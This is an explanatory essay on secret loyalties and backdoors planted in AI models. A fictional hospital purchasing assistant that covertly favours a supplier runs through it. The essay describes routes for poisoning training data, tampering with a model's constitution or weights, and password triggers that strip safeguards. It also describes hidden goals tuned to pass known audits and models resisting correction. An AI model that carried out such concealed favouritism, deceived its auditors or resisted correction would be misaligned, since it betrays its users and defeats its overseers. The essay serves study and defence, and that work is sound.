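# Hidden Goals and Secret Loyalties Planted in AI Models

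## What it means to plant a loyalty in a model

An AI model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance one actor's interests without telling the people who rely on it. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI assistant for purchasing. The assistant reads tender documents, compares bids and drafts a recommendation for the buyer. It does this well, catching expired certificates and sums that don't add up. Ostrand, a medical equipment supplier, is a regular bidder. When the bids are far apart, the assistant recommends the best one. When they are close and Ostrand's is among them, it spends a full paragraph on a rival's weak warranty but mentions Ostrand's only briefly, or it suggests giving delivery times a little more weight this year. A buyer who checks any one of these recommendations will find it defensible. Over several years, Ostrand wins contracts it would otherwise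 have lost, without anyone at the hospitals knowing why.

Ostrand is the principal here, meaning the person, organisation or state that a loyal model serves. The implanter is whoever put the loyalty into the model, and may be someone else. A contractor who prepared training data might have done it for a payment from Ostrand, or an engineer with Ostrand shares might have done it without the company's knowledge. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) name hostile states and executives at AI companies among the possible principals. Under their definition, the model must advance a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. Their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused this on purpose.

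The loyalty is to Ostrand's interests, whatever they turn out to be. If the developers had instead trained the assistant to avoid waste, and Ostrand sold reusable instruments, the assistant would often favour Ostrand, but only until Ostrand switched to disposables. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* counts a model as secretly loyal only if it would keep favouring the principal after such a change. It also allows the principal to be a role, such as the presidency, whoever holds it. And it describes milder signs of loyalty than actively promoting someone's interests. A model may do better work for the principal than for others, or ignore its usual limits when it believes a request comes from Ostrand's sales staff. It may also rate the principal too highly, for example by accepting Ostrand's account of a failed delivery at face value.

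### Where someone could interfere

Developers make a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run a large collection of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it is good at predicting how a text continues. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. People and other models write examples of good answers and grade the model's attempts, and the developers use these examples and grades to adjust the weights again. A company that wants an assistant for purchasing may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This dataset might contain several thousand old tenders, each with an experienced buyer's recommendation. Once the assistant is in use, its operator puts written instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation.

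An implanter could interfere at any of these points. Someone could put pages on the web for a developer to collect, add doctored tenders to the fine-tuning set, or corrupt the grades. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Someone with deeper access could edit the weights directly, rewrite the system prompt, or replace the finished model.

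These routes leave different traces. Anyone with access to a doctored system prompt can read it, but training only changes the numbers in the model's weights. An engineer who opens the file finds no mention of Ostrand, just billions of values that look like those of any other model. Joe Kwon, the lead author of the position paper, points to a case in between. Some developers steer post-training with a document of general principles, often called a constitution. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon (2026) suggests that an attacker who altered such a document might instil a general goal without writing many poisoned examples, since the document is meant to instil general goals.

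### What a loyalty adds to a backdoor

Security researchers have known about a simpler relative of the secret loyalty, the backdoor, for almost a decade. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a set signal, the trigger, is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that someone who trains a neural network on another's behalf can hide a backdoor in it. In one experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in a network that read American street signs, mainly by poisoning its training set with images that carried the trigger and a false label. The network lost less than 1% in accuracy on clean images, but it could mistake a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed-limit sign. Even after the researchers retrained the network to read Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

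Gu and colleagues formally stated two conditions the attack has to meet. Let F be the network an honest trainer would have returned and F′ the one the attacker returns. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise.

- The accuracy of F′ on data that the user has held back for testing must reach a*, the level at which the user accepts the network.
- For every input x with P(x) = 1, the output F′(x) must differ from F(x).

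Ordinary testing checks only the first condition. The user's held-out images contain no Post-it notes, so a network can score perfectly on them and still meet the second condition.

Later researchers made triggers harder to spot. Some triggers vary from one input to the next, and others are the topic of a text rather than a particular word. In all this work, as Kwon observes, the attacker still chooses the harmful behaviour during training. In April 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, published a report on AI-enabled coups that started instead from the person who would profit. It warned that a few people could seize power with the help of AI systems that serve only them, and it distinguished systems openly loyal to the head of an institution from systems whose loyalty is secret. The position paper by Kwon and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, focused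 on secret loyalties and asked technical researchers to treat them as a distinct problem.

An attacker who plants a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response in advance. For example, a purchasing assistant with a backdoor might add five points to Ostrand's quality score whenever a tender carries a certain reference number. It will add them even when Ostrand is already winning, when five points are too few to matter, or when an investigator has asked for that tender to be scored again. With a goal-directed loyalty, the attacker fixes only the goal, such as "advance Ostrand's interests", and the model works out how to pursue it in each situation. It may play down a warranty problem in one tender, find reasons to cancel and restart another that Ostrand is bound to lose, and do nothing during the month of the annual audit.

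A secret loyalty requires abilities that a backdoor does not. According to Kwon, the model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection, and choose a suitable action. Because the model chooses its own actions, the implanter does not have to foresee any particular tender, and an investigator has no fixed pair of signal and response to look for. Methods that search for a short path from trigger to output may therefore find nothing.

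The implanter gives up some control in exchange for this flexibility. A backdoor that adds five points needs no interpretation, but "Ostrand's interests" could mean what the chief executive orders or what raises profits over ten years, and the two can conflict. If new owners take over the company, the model has to settle which Ostrand it serves. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists many such puzzles, some of them comic, to argue that serving a person is a much less definite goal than producing as many paperclips as possible.

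Kwon expected that planting a goal would take considerably more poisoned data than planting a reflex, because the model would have to learn about the principal and generalise to new situations. One reader of the post disagreed strongly. The reader argued that a large model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret sympathiser would behave, and that a few lines of instructions would be enough to make the model act like one. The reader added that training text is full of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who push an agenda while trying to hide it, so a small amount of training should be enough to bring out that behaviour. Kwon agreed that the model already has this knowledge, but still thought it would be hard to make it pursue the principal's interests across very different tasks through training data alone.

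Lamerton and Roger (2026) provide a little evidence on this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They found that models from the same Qwen family learned a fixed trigger almost completely within a thousand examples, but learned a narrow loyalty to a politician much more slowly. This supports Kwon only up to a point, because the loyal models also had to learn not to extend the loyalty to similar politicians or show it in similar conversations. Some of the extra training may have taught them that precision rather than anything like a goal.

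The line between reflex and goal is also not sharp. A model could respond to a trigger by writing out a goal as text and then acting on it, an idea Kwon credits to Fabien Roger. The first step would be a learned association, as in a backdoor, but the steps after it would look like reasoning towards a goal.

### Two dimensions

Because the difference is one of degree, Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of situations that activate the loyalty. At the narrow end, a single trigger defined by the attacker activates it. At the broad end, the model examines every exchange for an opportunity to act on it, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls "continuous, model-assessed context". Action breadth is how far the model chooses for itself what to do for the principal, from giving one response set in training to doing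 whatever seems most useful at the time. The hospital group's assistant could combine narrow or broad activation with narrow or broad action.

| | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a tender carries a certain reference number, the assistant adds five points to Ostrand's quality score. | When a tender is for scanners, the assistant does whatever it judges will win Ostrand the contract: it may propose new criteria, draft awkward questions for a rival or advise a delay. |
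| **Broad activation** | The assistant looks for an opening in every conversation, including those about budgets or repairs, and always does the same thing with it: it proposes that the buyer invite Ostrand to bid. | The assistant looks for an opening in every conversation and picks the means as well. It may recommend a repair schedule that makes old machines fall due for replacement just as Ostrand's new range comes out. |

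The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor with a beneficiary. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, worries most about the other three corners and gives a hypothetical example of each. The top right example is a model that behaves well until it recognises that its task is AI safety research, and then sabotages the work. The bottom left example is a model that drops its normal refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal. The bottom right example is a model that constantly looks for opportunities and takes any action it judges unlikely enough to be discovered.

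Lamerton and Roger use one dimension instead of two, running from fixed-trigger backdoors through narrow secret loyalties to full ones. They define a narrow loyalty statistically. When its activation condition holds, the trained model must be measurably more likely than the original model to produce output that favours the principal. Otherwise, it must behave as the original did. The loyalty must also be in place before deployment, cause harm once active, and be embedded deeply enough that the model does not reveal it.

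A loyalty in this sense is a change in how often a model makes certain choices, which makes it hard to prove. Suppose an honest assistant would recommend Ostrand in 30 out of 100 close tenders and a loyal one recommends it in 45. Any one of those 45 recommendations could be one that an honest assistant would also have made. To find the loyalty, someone has to compare the total with the number expected from an honest assistant.

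Researchers have so far built only fairly narrow loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls it "the open question" whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when or how to act.

### Always on, or behind a password

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, classifies attacks by a more practical test, whether the attacker needs a password. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Davidson presents as a rough research note, describes three attacks. In the first, the loyalty is always on, and the model pursues its hidden goal with all its strategic awareness. In the second, the model is honest until a password appears and pursues the hidden goal from then on. In the third, the password removes all safeguards, so the model follows any instruction that comes after it. A buyer's assistant of this last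 type would normally refuse to forge a reference for Ostrand, but would do it for anyone who typed the password first.

Davidson thinks these attacks could go far beyond crooked purchasing and become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. An always-on loyal model that did such research could pass its loyalty to later models. If a password triggers the loyalty, an insider would first have to put the phrase where working copies of the model would read it, such as the company's code or the system prompt, and those copies would then pass it on to others. The third attack gives the insider an obedient tool, which could help plant a loyalty in a later model or win over the models meant to report such an attempt. Davidson finds this attack much less worrying than the other two, but suspects it may be much harder to defend against.

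Strictly speaking, the password that removes safeguards does not create a loyalty, because the model has no principal. It serves anyone who knows the phrase, including a competitor of Ostrand's if the phrase leaks. Banerjee therefore lists it as a "related example" beside the loyalties that need a particular condition. It belongs in the same discussion because it is planted by the same means, and because someone who holds such a password can use it to plant an actual loyalty.

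### Open loyalty, sabotage and accident

Suppose Ostrand gave the assistant away free and stated in the manual that it favours Ostrand's products. The assistant might be just as biased, but the hospitals could discount its advice or buy a different one. A developer can also state an open loyalty like this in a model specification, the document it publishes to describe how its model should behave. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret loyalties are meant to escape all three and so need technical defences. An open loyalty can still be a serious danger, for example if an army's AI systems openly obey one general, and the coup report covers both open and hidden loyalties.

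Disclosure can also be partial. If the vendor has told only the purchasing director about the tilt, the rival bidders still don't know, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* includes "other affected parties" among those who ought to. Banerjee instead defines the loyalty as one concealed from legitimate actors "including the AI developer". Under that wording, it is unclear what to call a loyalty that a whole company has agreed to plant in its own product. The research agenda's wider definition covers this case, and a hospital that buys the product has good reason to prefer it.

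Sabotage differs from loyalty in that the attacker profits from the model's failure itself. Gu and colleagues already allowed for an "untargeted" attack, in which the trigger only has to make the network give a wrong answer. A competitor of the assistant's maker might poison the assistant's training data in this way so that it misreads prices and loses customers. If the names on two bids were swapped, a loyal assistant would change its advice, while a sabotaged one would make the same sort of mistakes as before. A loyal model can also use sabotage as a method, as in Banerjee's example of the safety research.

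A model can also have an accidental loyalty, which is favour towards an actor that arises in training without anyone intending it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its own origins. If xAI's explanation is right, the loyalty was accidental. The hospitals could just as easily end up with one. An assistant fine-tuned on ten years of tenders from a buyer who favoured Ostrand would learn to favour Ostrand too, and an investigation would find nobody who had planted the loyalty.

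## Deciding whether it is misuse, a security breach or misalignment

Suppose one of the hospitals notices that Ostrand has won 45 of the last 100 close tenders and complains to the company that built the assistant. A large AI developer may have three teams that could take the complaint. The abuse team looks for people who use the model to do harm, the security team protects the company's systems, and the alignment team studies whether models pursue the goals they should. The choice of label matters mainly because whichever team takes the complaint will run the checks it knows, and nobody may run the others.

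There is a good case for calling it misuse, because somebody wants Ostrand to win and is using a model to make that happen, as they might use a forged invoice. Treating it as misuse leads investigators to look into motives, payments and opportunities. This can uncover evidence, such as a bank transfer, that they could not find by studying the model's weights.

A security specialist would leave the question of motive for later and start from the fact that someone changed a system in a way its users never agreed to. The security profession has decades of practice in dealing with this by restricting who can make changes, logging every change, and comparing the system with the log. These measures also work before any harm occurs, since people need access to the training process to plant anything in it.

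But the hospitals have a model that pursues and hides a goal its overseers did not choose, which is what alignment researchers mean by a misaligned model. The person who implanted the goal may have been paid and left long ago, while the assistant still favours Ostrand in tenders that person never imagined. An auditor who has only the finished model must look for a hidden goal, regardless of who put it there.

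### How the published taxonomies place it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It sorts risks by who has bad intent, because stopping a bad human takes different measures from stopping a bad AI. In misuse, a user "intentionally instructs the AI system" to do something harmful that its developer did not want. In misalignment, "the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". The other two areas are mistakes, where the model did not know it would cause harm, and structural risks, where no single person or system is at fault.

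Under these definitions, the purchasing assistant is misaligned, because the buyers who use it have asked for nothing harmful and "knowingly" is broader than it sounds. Shah and colleagues include any harm caused by the model or its training process, and they list incorrect training data, such as the doctored tenders, as one cause. Their worked examples are accidents, though, such as human raters rewarding a model for agreeing with them, and their defences are designed for accidents too. They recommend better feedback in training and closer monitoring afterwards, which may reveal the assistant's bias but not who planted it. Their security measures mostly aim to prevent theft of the weights, whereas someone planting a hidden loyalty alters the model without stealing it. They also recommend limiting access to the weights, which would hinder both theft and tampering.

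The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts planted hidden goals under malicious use. A box in its chapter on cyberattacks describes "tampering", which means interfering with a system's development "to alter its behaviour when deployed", and gives the examples of backdoors and "hidden objectives" that covertly guide a model. The report puts loss of control over AI under malfunctions, so a planted hidden goal and an accidental one fall into different categories.

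Bengio and colleagues add that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but some experts expect ordinary security to keep attackers out of real systems. But in a case from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned a backdoor from it that let users bypass its safeguards. The case shows that an outsider can get a backdoor into a commercial model, though a loyalty is harder to plant because it has to serve someone in particular.

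The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks first by the attacker's objective. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an integrity violation as "an AI system being forced to misperform against its intended objectives", with results that suit the attacker, and misuse enablement as a "circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner". Ostrand's tilt is therefore an integrity violation, while a password that removes a model's safeguards enables misuse, even if the same attacker plants both by the same method.

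The taxonomy fits narrow loyalties better than broad ones. Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor as requiring a particular pattern in the input and a behaviour that the attacker selected. An assistant that looks for openings in every conversation has no such pattern or selected behaviour. They also leave out flaws that arise without an adversary, so a defender would have to know that there was an attacker before knowing whether the taxonomy applies, and the hospitals do not know whether there was one.

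Security specialists traditionally divide their work into keeping secrets (confidentiality), keeping systems uncorrupted (integrity) and keeping them running (availability). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), apply these categories to the most advanced AI systems. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, knocking out a data centre breaches availability, and planting a backdoor breaches integrity. They argue that integrity gets the least attention. Companies already have a financial reason to prevent outages, and the research organisation RAND has written a framework for protecting weights from theft, but there is no equivalent framework for integrity. Among attacks on integrity, they distinguish sabotage from subversion, which makes a model work for the attacker, and they class secret loyalties as the most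 sophisticated kind of subversion.

### When the developer's own leaders plant it

Suppose the chief executive of the company that makes the assistant owns Ostrand shares and orders the tilt. By Shah and colleagues' definitions, this is neither misuse nor misalignment, because the model is doing what its developer intends. It is also not a mistake or a structural risk, because someone meant it to happen. If a company's intent were defined as whatever its board has approved, an executive who deceived the board would be acting against that intent, but this definition wouldn't help if the whole leadership agreed to the tilt. NIST's wording has a similar problem, since a system's owner has a strong claim to decide its "intended objectives".

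Banerjee and Aarne handle this case better because they want AI systems to be free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A change that a chief executive has authorised is still secret if the hospitals don't know about it. This wording does not give the security team much power to stop such a change, however. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

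Their definition has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't cover bias nobody planted. If the assistant learned to favour Ostrand from old tenders that nobody had tampered with, then nobody modified it and its integrity is intact by this definition, even though its advice is just as biased.

### Where the goal came from, and what it is

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* offers a way to separate these matters, based on whether a hidden goal was planted or accidental and whether it is loyalty to a principal or something else. The grid below applies both distinctions to the hospitals.

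| | Loyalty to a principal | Another goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | A contractor takes Ostrand's money and adds doctored tenders to the fine-tuning set. | An engineer who opposes animal testing secretly trains the assistant to mark down every supplier that does it. |
| **Accidental** | The fine-tuning set holds ten years of decisions by a buyer who favoured Ostrand, and the assistant picks up the habit. | Training rewards the assistant whenever a buyer accepts its advice, and it learns to recommend whatever will pass without questions. |

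People tend to think of only two of these cells, the planted loyalty and the accidental other goal, and the essay accepts that most of the risk lies there. It treats a planted ideology as unlikely because few people with access to a developer's training process hold a deeply unpopular creed, whereas many are self-interested. Loyalty is also easier to specify, because an implanter who wants a model to share all their values has to spell them out, but a loyal model can get instructions from the implanter later.

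Accidental loyalties are more plausible. A model knows which company made it, so "help my maker" is a simple goal for it to learn, and its training text is full of people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. Such a loyalty is less dangerous than a planted one because no principal is planning to use it. A chief executive who discovered it would be more likely to report it, although the essay includes a guess that "probably at least two" heads of AI labs would side with the model instead.

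The origin of a hidden goal determines what evidence exists outside the model. A planted goal had to get in through data, grades, code or weights, and each route may leave logs or a history of changes. What the goal is affects which tests will work on the model itself. A model with a secret loyalty may need to recognise its principal and find out what the principal currently wants, so a tester can pose as the principal and see how the model responds. This test can work whether or not someone planted the loyalty.

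Investigators will often learn what a model's hidden loyalty is before they learn how it arose. By swapping the names on old bids, they could establish within days that the assistant favours Ostrand. But a bribed contractor and a biased buyer could leave behind identical tenders, and training on those tenders would produce identical models. A guilty insider could therefore claim that the loyalty was an accident. This excuse is more plausible when the principal is prominent in ordinary text. A model might pick up a habit of consulting Elon Musk's views by accident, but it is unlikely to become devoted to an obscure employee of its developer that way. Signs that someone had optimised the loyalty to escape notice would be far more incriminating than the loyalty itself.

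One reader of the essay described a case that fits none of the categories neatly. A chief executive could discover that a model has an accidental goal of its own and make a deal with it. The model would then serve the executive while the deal lasted, although no one had trained it to be loyal.

### Are planted loyalties easier to defend against?

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee argues that defending against planted loyalties is "strictly easier" than defending against accidental misalignment, and gives five reasons.

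The method used to plant a loyalty may also provide a way to detect it. A defender with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can plant loyalties in test models and study what tampering looks like. The attacker will also want to confirm that the loyalty took hold, which requires some way of detecting it. Banerjee calls this a weak claim about what is possible, not a prediction. The best reply is in *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, which points out that an implanter who knows the audits can keep adjusting the model until it passes them, using computers the developer never sees. The implanter's own check may also depend on a secret, such as a password, that the auditor lacks. Ordinary training involves no such preparation for the audit, though the resulting model may still recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now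 distinguish tests from real use more often.

Banerjee also expects implanters to rely on AI systems that do AI research, because planting a sophisticated loyalty will be too difficult for one person. At some point a human must tell such a system what to do in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor its staff's chat logs instead of trying to work out what very capable models are thinking. This would catch an engineer who used the company's own assistant, but not a contractor who wrote doctored tenders by hand, an outsider who poisoned public web pages, or anyone who did the work on private hardware. It would also depend on executives leaving the monitoring on for themselves.

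Another argument is that a principal is unlikely to get into every AI company, so models from different companies can check one another's work. This protects less against accidental misalignment, because if alignment is very hard, every company may fail at it together. Banerjee concedes that the cross-check fails if one company pulls far ahead, and thinks such a lead is more likely than not. Even without a clear leader, an attacker may not need every model. Tom Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a coup could succeed if 10% of the relevant AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Loyalties could also spread between companies, since several developers may collect the same poisoned web page or buy data from the same contractor.

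The fourth reason is that a defender needs to catch each attacker only once. A company can dismiss the engineer responsible and train a new model with more confidence, whereas whatever produced an accidental goal may produce another in the next run. Banerjee admits, however, that states are hard to shut out even after they are caught. Finding the loyalty also does not identify who planted it. The model's behaviour points to Ostrand, but Ostrand may know nothing about it. An employee who owns Ostrand shares could have acted alone, or a rival could have planted the loyalty to discredit Ostrand.

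This argument leads to deterrence, which has no counterpart for accidents. An implanter has a career, money and freedom to lose. Let G be what the implanter expects to gain, L what punishment would cost them, and p the chance that someone both finds the loyalty and traces it back. A calculating implanter will hold off if

p × L > G.

A contractor who would earn €50,000 from Ostrand but lose €1 million in future income and legal penalties if caught has reason to refuse once p exceeds 5%. Better audits raise p only if investigators can also trace what the audits find to its source. Deterrence is weak against someone trying to seize a government, because the gain is enormous and success would remove the people who impose the punishment.

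Banerjee's last reason is that there are few plausible principals. For attempts to seize power, Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if technical insiders are included. An auditor can test for loyalty to each of them, but not for every goal that might emerge by accident. However, the auditor also has to guess when the model would act on its loyalty. In the scenario Lamerton and Roger built, the model was loyal to a politician, but it acted on that loyalty only when a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. It then encouraged the user to act. An auditor who tested for loyalty to that politician in other kinds of conversation would have seen a normal assistant. Testing every name in every plausible situation quickly becomes a lot of work, and a commercial principal like Ostrand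 would not be on Banerjee's list.

A planted loyalty is not always easier to detect than an accidental goal. A developer that controls its own data, logs and staff access has sources of evidence about a planted loyalty that it would lack for an accidental goal. A hospital that sees only the finished assistant has few of those sources, and whoever planted the loyalty may have practised on the tests the hospital plans to use.

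### The implanter's own alignment problem

Planting a secret loyalty is difficult, which is some comfort to defenders. To make a model loyal to Ostrand, an attacker must get it to pursue one particular goal reliably in situations it wasn't trained on, which is a version of the alignment problem. Researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code, without mentioning values, found that the models became malicious in general and even endorsed enslaving humans. An attacker who wants a discreet loyalty could likewise end up with a model that behaves conspicuously or can't be controlled.

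The attacker and the defender can both lose, because any dangerous hidden goal harms the defender but only the intended one helps the attacker. An attacker might hand power to a supposedly loyal system and then discover that it had a different goal all along. If alignment is very hard, this risk should deter some attackers, but a ruthless one might still accept a 90% risk of disaster for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

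Banerjee doubts that unintended generalisation will protect anyone for long, because the loyalties researchers have planted so far have mostly behaved as planned. But those loyalties were narrow. Someone with more ambitious aims would also need the loyalty to survive months of further training, which may require teaching the model to resist correction. If they got the goal slightly wrong, the model might resist their corrections too.

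Progress in alignment could make the implanter's task easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by making systems follow human goals more faithfully. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they call for robustness, control measures and good governance alongside alignment. The difficulty of the implanter's task gives the hospitals little protection in any case, because a model can have a modest bias towards one supplier without understanding Ostrand's deepest interests.

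### One complaint, three teams

Suppose a data contractor paid by Ostrand slipped 300 doctored tenders into a delivery of 6,000. The developer fine-tuned the assistant on them, signed the finished weights and shipped the assistant.

If the abuse team takes the complaint, it searches the hospitals' accounts for anyone who told the assistant to favour Ostrand. It also looks for attempts to get round the safeguards and for hidden instructions in the bids. Because the person who intended the harm never had a user account, the team finds only buyers asking ordinary questions and closes the case.

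The security team first computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and finds that it matches the signed release. The access logs show no intruder. Both results are correct, but the contractor had permission to deliver data and supplied the bad tenders before the release was signed. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, signatures, hashes and records of a model's lineage make a system more transparent but do not by themselves establish that it behaves safely. The team might still find the contractor by reviewing every data delivery, but it would not know what to look for without knowing which supplier the assistant favours.

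The alignment team learns the most about the model. It reruns the same 100 tenders on the version before fine-tuning, which recommends Ostrand in 30 of them. If an honest assistant had a 30% chance of choosing Ostrand in each tender, it would reach 45 or more only about once in a thousand such sets. So the tilt is real and entered during fine-tuning. The team has seen many models pick up odd habits from old data and assumes this is another. It orders a fresh batch of tenders from the same contractor, retrains the assistant and reports the problem solved.

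### What changes when the teams share the case

A joint classification would record the complaint as a suspected loyalty of unknown origin, with one person responsible for it until the origin is known or there is no more evidence to examine. When a risk belongs to more than one area, Shah and colleagues already recommend using the defences from each. The order of work in the Ostrand case would also change, with the security team preserving the weights, data and logs before the alignment team retrained anything. Once the alignment team had traced the tilt to fine-tuning, the security team would know which deliveries to examine, and the abuse team could ask who had handled them and whether Ostrand had paid any of those people.

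The developer would also keep some of its tests secret from anyone who can influence training, since an implanter can prepare for tests they know about. It would give all three teams a way to report their findings to a board member or outside auditor whom the chief executive cannot overrule, in case the chief executive, whom they all work for, is the implanter.

Investigating every quirk this way would be too much work, and most quirks are accidents. A reasonable threshold for investigating is that the model consistently favours an identifiable actor who would gain from it. The hospitals can hold their supplier to the same standard. If the supplier answers the complaint with proof that the weights match the signed release, the hospitals should ask who supplied the fine-tuning data and how the assistant behaves when the names on the bids are swapped.

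## Working out who could plant a loyalty, and when it would matter

The hospitals can't investigate everyone who has had access to their purchasing assistant, so they have to decide whom to worry about. Security specialists do this with a threat model, which lists the possible attackers, what each of them wants, what each can access and what might deter or stop them. For a secret loyalty, the list should include anyone who might plant one. Ostrand would profit if the assistant favoured it, but it has no access to the assistant, so it would need help from someone who does or a way to get its own material into the training data.

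The easiest place to start is with what the assistant was built from and runs on: web pages, graded answers, 6,000 old tenders, a system prompt and rented servers. Somebody wrote, chose or handled each of these. The hospitals will be able to rule out many of those people by asking what they would gain from planting a loyalty and whether they would know how.

### Who can reach what

Banerjee and Aarne built a threat model of this kind for the most advanced AI systems. They name four kinds of attacker (states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups) and regard poisoned training data as the main route. Anyone can publish text on the open web, where developers collect pre-training data, and as few as 250 documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor. But an outsider can't tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect, so Banerjee and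 Aarne call this route "spray and pray". Post-training data is mostly private, so the attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that will pass them.

The table combines the routes they give for each attacker with their account of which stages an outsider can reach. They treat the supply chain mainly as a route for states, so the table adds a row for suppliers.

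| Possible implanter | Pre-training text | Post-training data and grades | Finished weights and system prompt | Banerjee and Aarne's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Can publish text, or break in and study the filters | Needs a break-in or a recruited employee | Needs the same, and could then swap in a poisoned model | Most likely to attack |
| Employee | Direct access in some jobs | Direct access in some jobs | Depends on permissions | Moderately likely |
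| Executive | Through staff or special access | Through staff or special access | May be able to override the controls on a release | No separate rating, but deserves particular scrutiny |
| Outsider without a state's resources | Can publish text and hope | Little, apart from public datasets and users' ratings | None without a break-in | Terrorists moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed; criminals not a leading concern |
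| Misaligned AI system | Whatever text it writes or filters for the developer | Whatever examples it writes or grades | Whatever its permissions allow | Not yet able, but may be soon |
| Supplier | The data it sells | The data it sells | Any copy of the model it stores or runs | No separate rating |

The columns on access are fairly reliable because they follow from who holds which permissions, but the last column rests on judgment. Banerjee and Aarne rank states first because states have money, skill and a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, but they cite no case of a state planting anything in an AI model. They rate insiders lower because the threat of prosecution deters people. They also think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, which is a guess about what companies do in private.

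The rows also overlap. A state that recruits an engineer gets the engineer's access, and the hospitals might never learn that a state was involved.

The low priority that Banerjee and Aarne give to direct changes to the weights already looks doubtful. They consider such changes easy to spot, but their examples are crude. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model noticeably worse. In November 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) described Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining it. When the trigger appears, the agent carries out the attacker's command. Comparing the file's hash with that of a trusted original would still expose any such change. But a buyer who downloads a model from an unofficial source may have no trusted original,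 and for that buyer direct changes belong much higher on the list.

The low rating for criminals also depends on the target. Banerjee and Aarne argue that ransomware pays better for less work, and they dismiss even a scheme to profit from trading shares that a model has been made to favour. That may be right for a frontier model with a large security team. It is less convincing for an assistant that a small company fine-tuned on a few thousand tenders, because a contractor would only need to slip in some bad examples. The hospitals should therefore put people with a financial motive near the top of their list and leave terrorists near the bottom. They might also remember that Ostrand could fill the web with flattering pages about its scanners, which overlaps with ordinary marketing.

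### What people have already done

Few cases of tampering have been documented, and none involves a proven secret loyalty, but they show which rows of the table are more than theoretical.

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the intern worked on an advertising technology team. According to Quinn, in *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*, the intern was apparently unhappy with how the company allocated its resources. Rumours put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, but ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and said that its large language models and commercial services were unaffected. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, *China’s ByteDance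 Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case*, 2024).

If ByteDance's account is right, even a very junior insider could get access to a training process and had their own motive to interfere, without prompting from an intelligence service. But the company alleged sabotage, which, unlike a planted loyalty, serves no principal. Sabotage also tends to be discovered because training goes badly and people look for the reason, whereas someone planting a loyalty wants training to go well.

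The next case involved a model's instructions rather than its weights. On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X had asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

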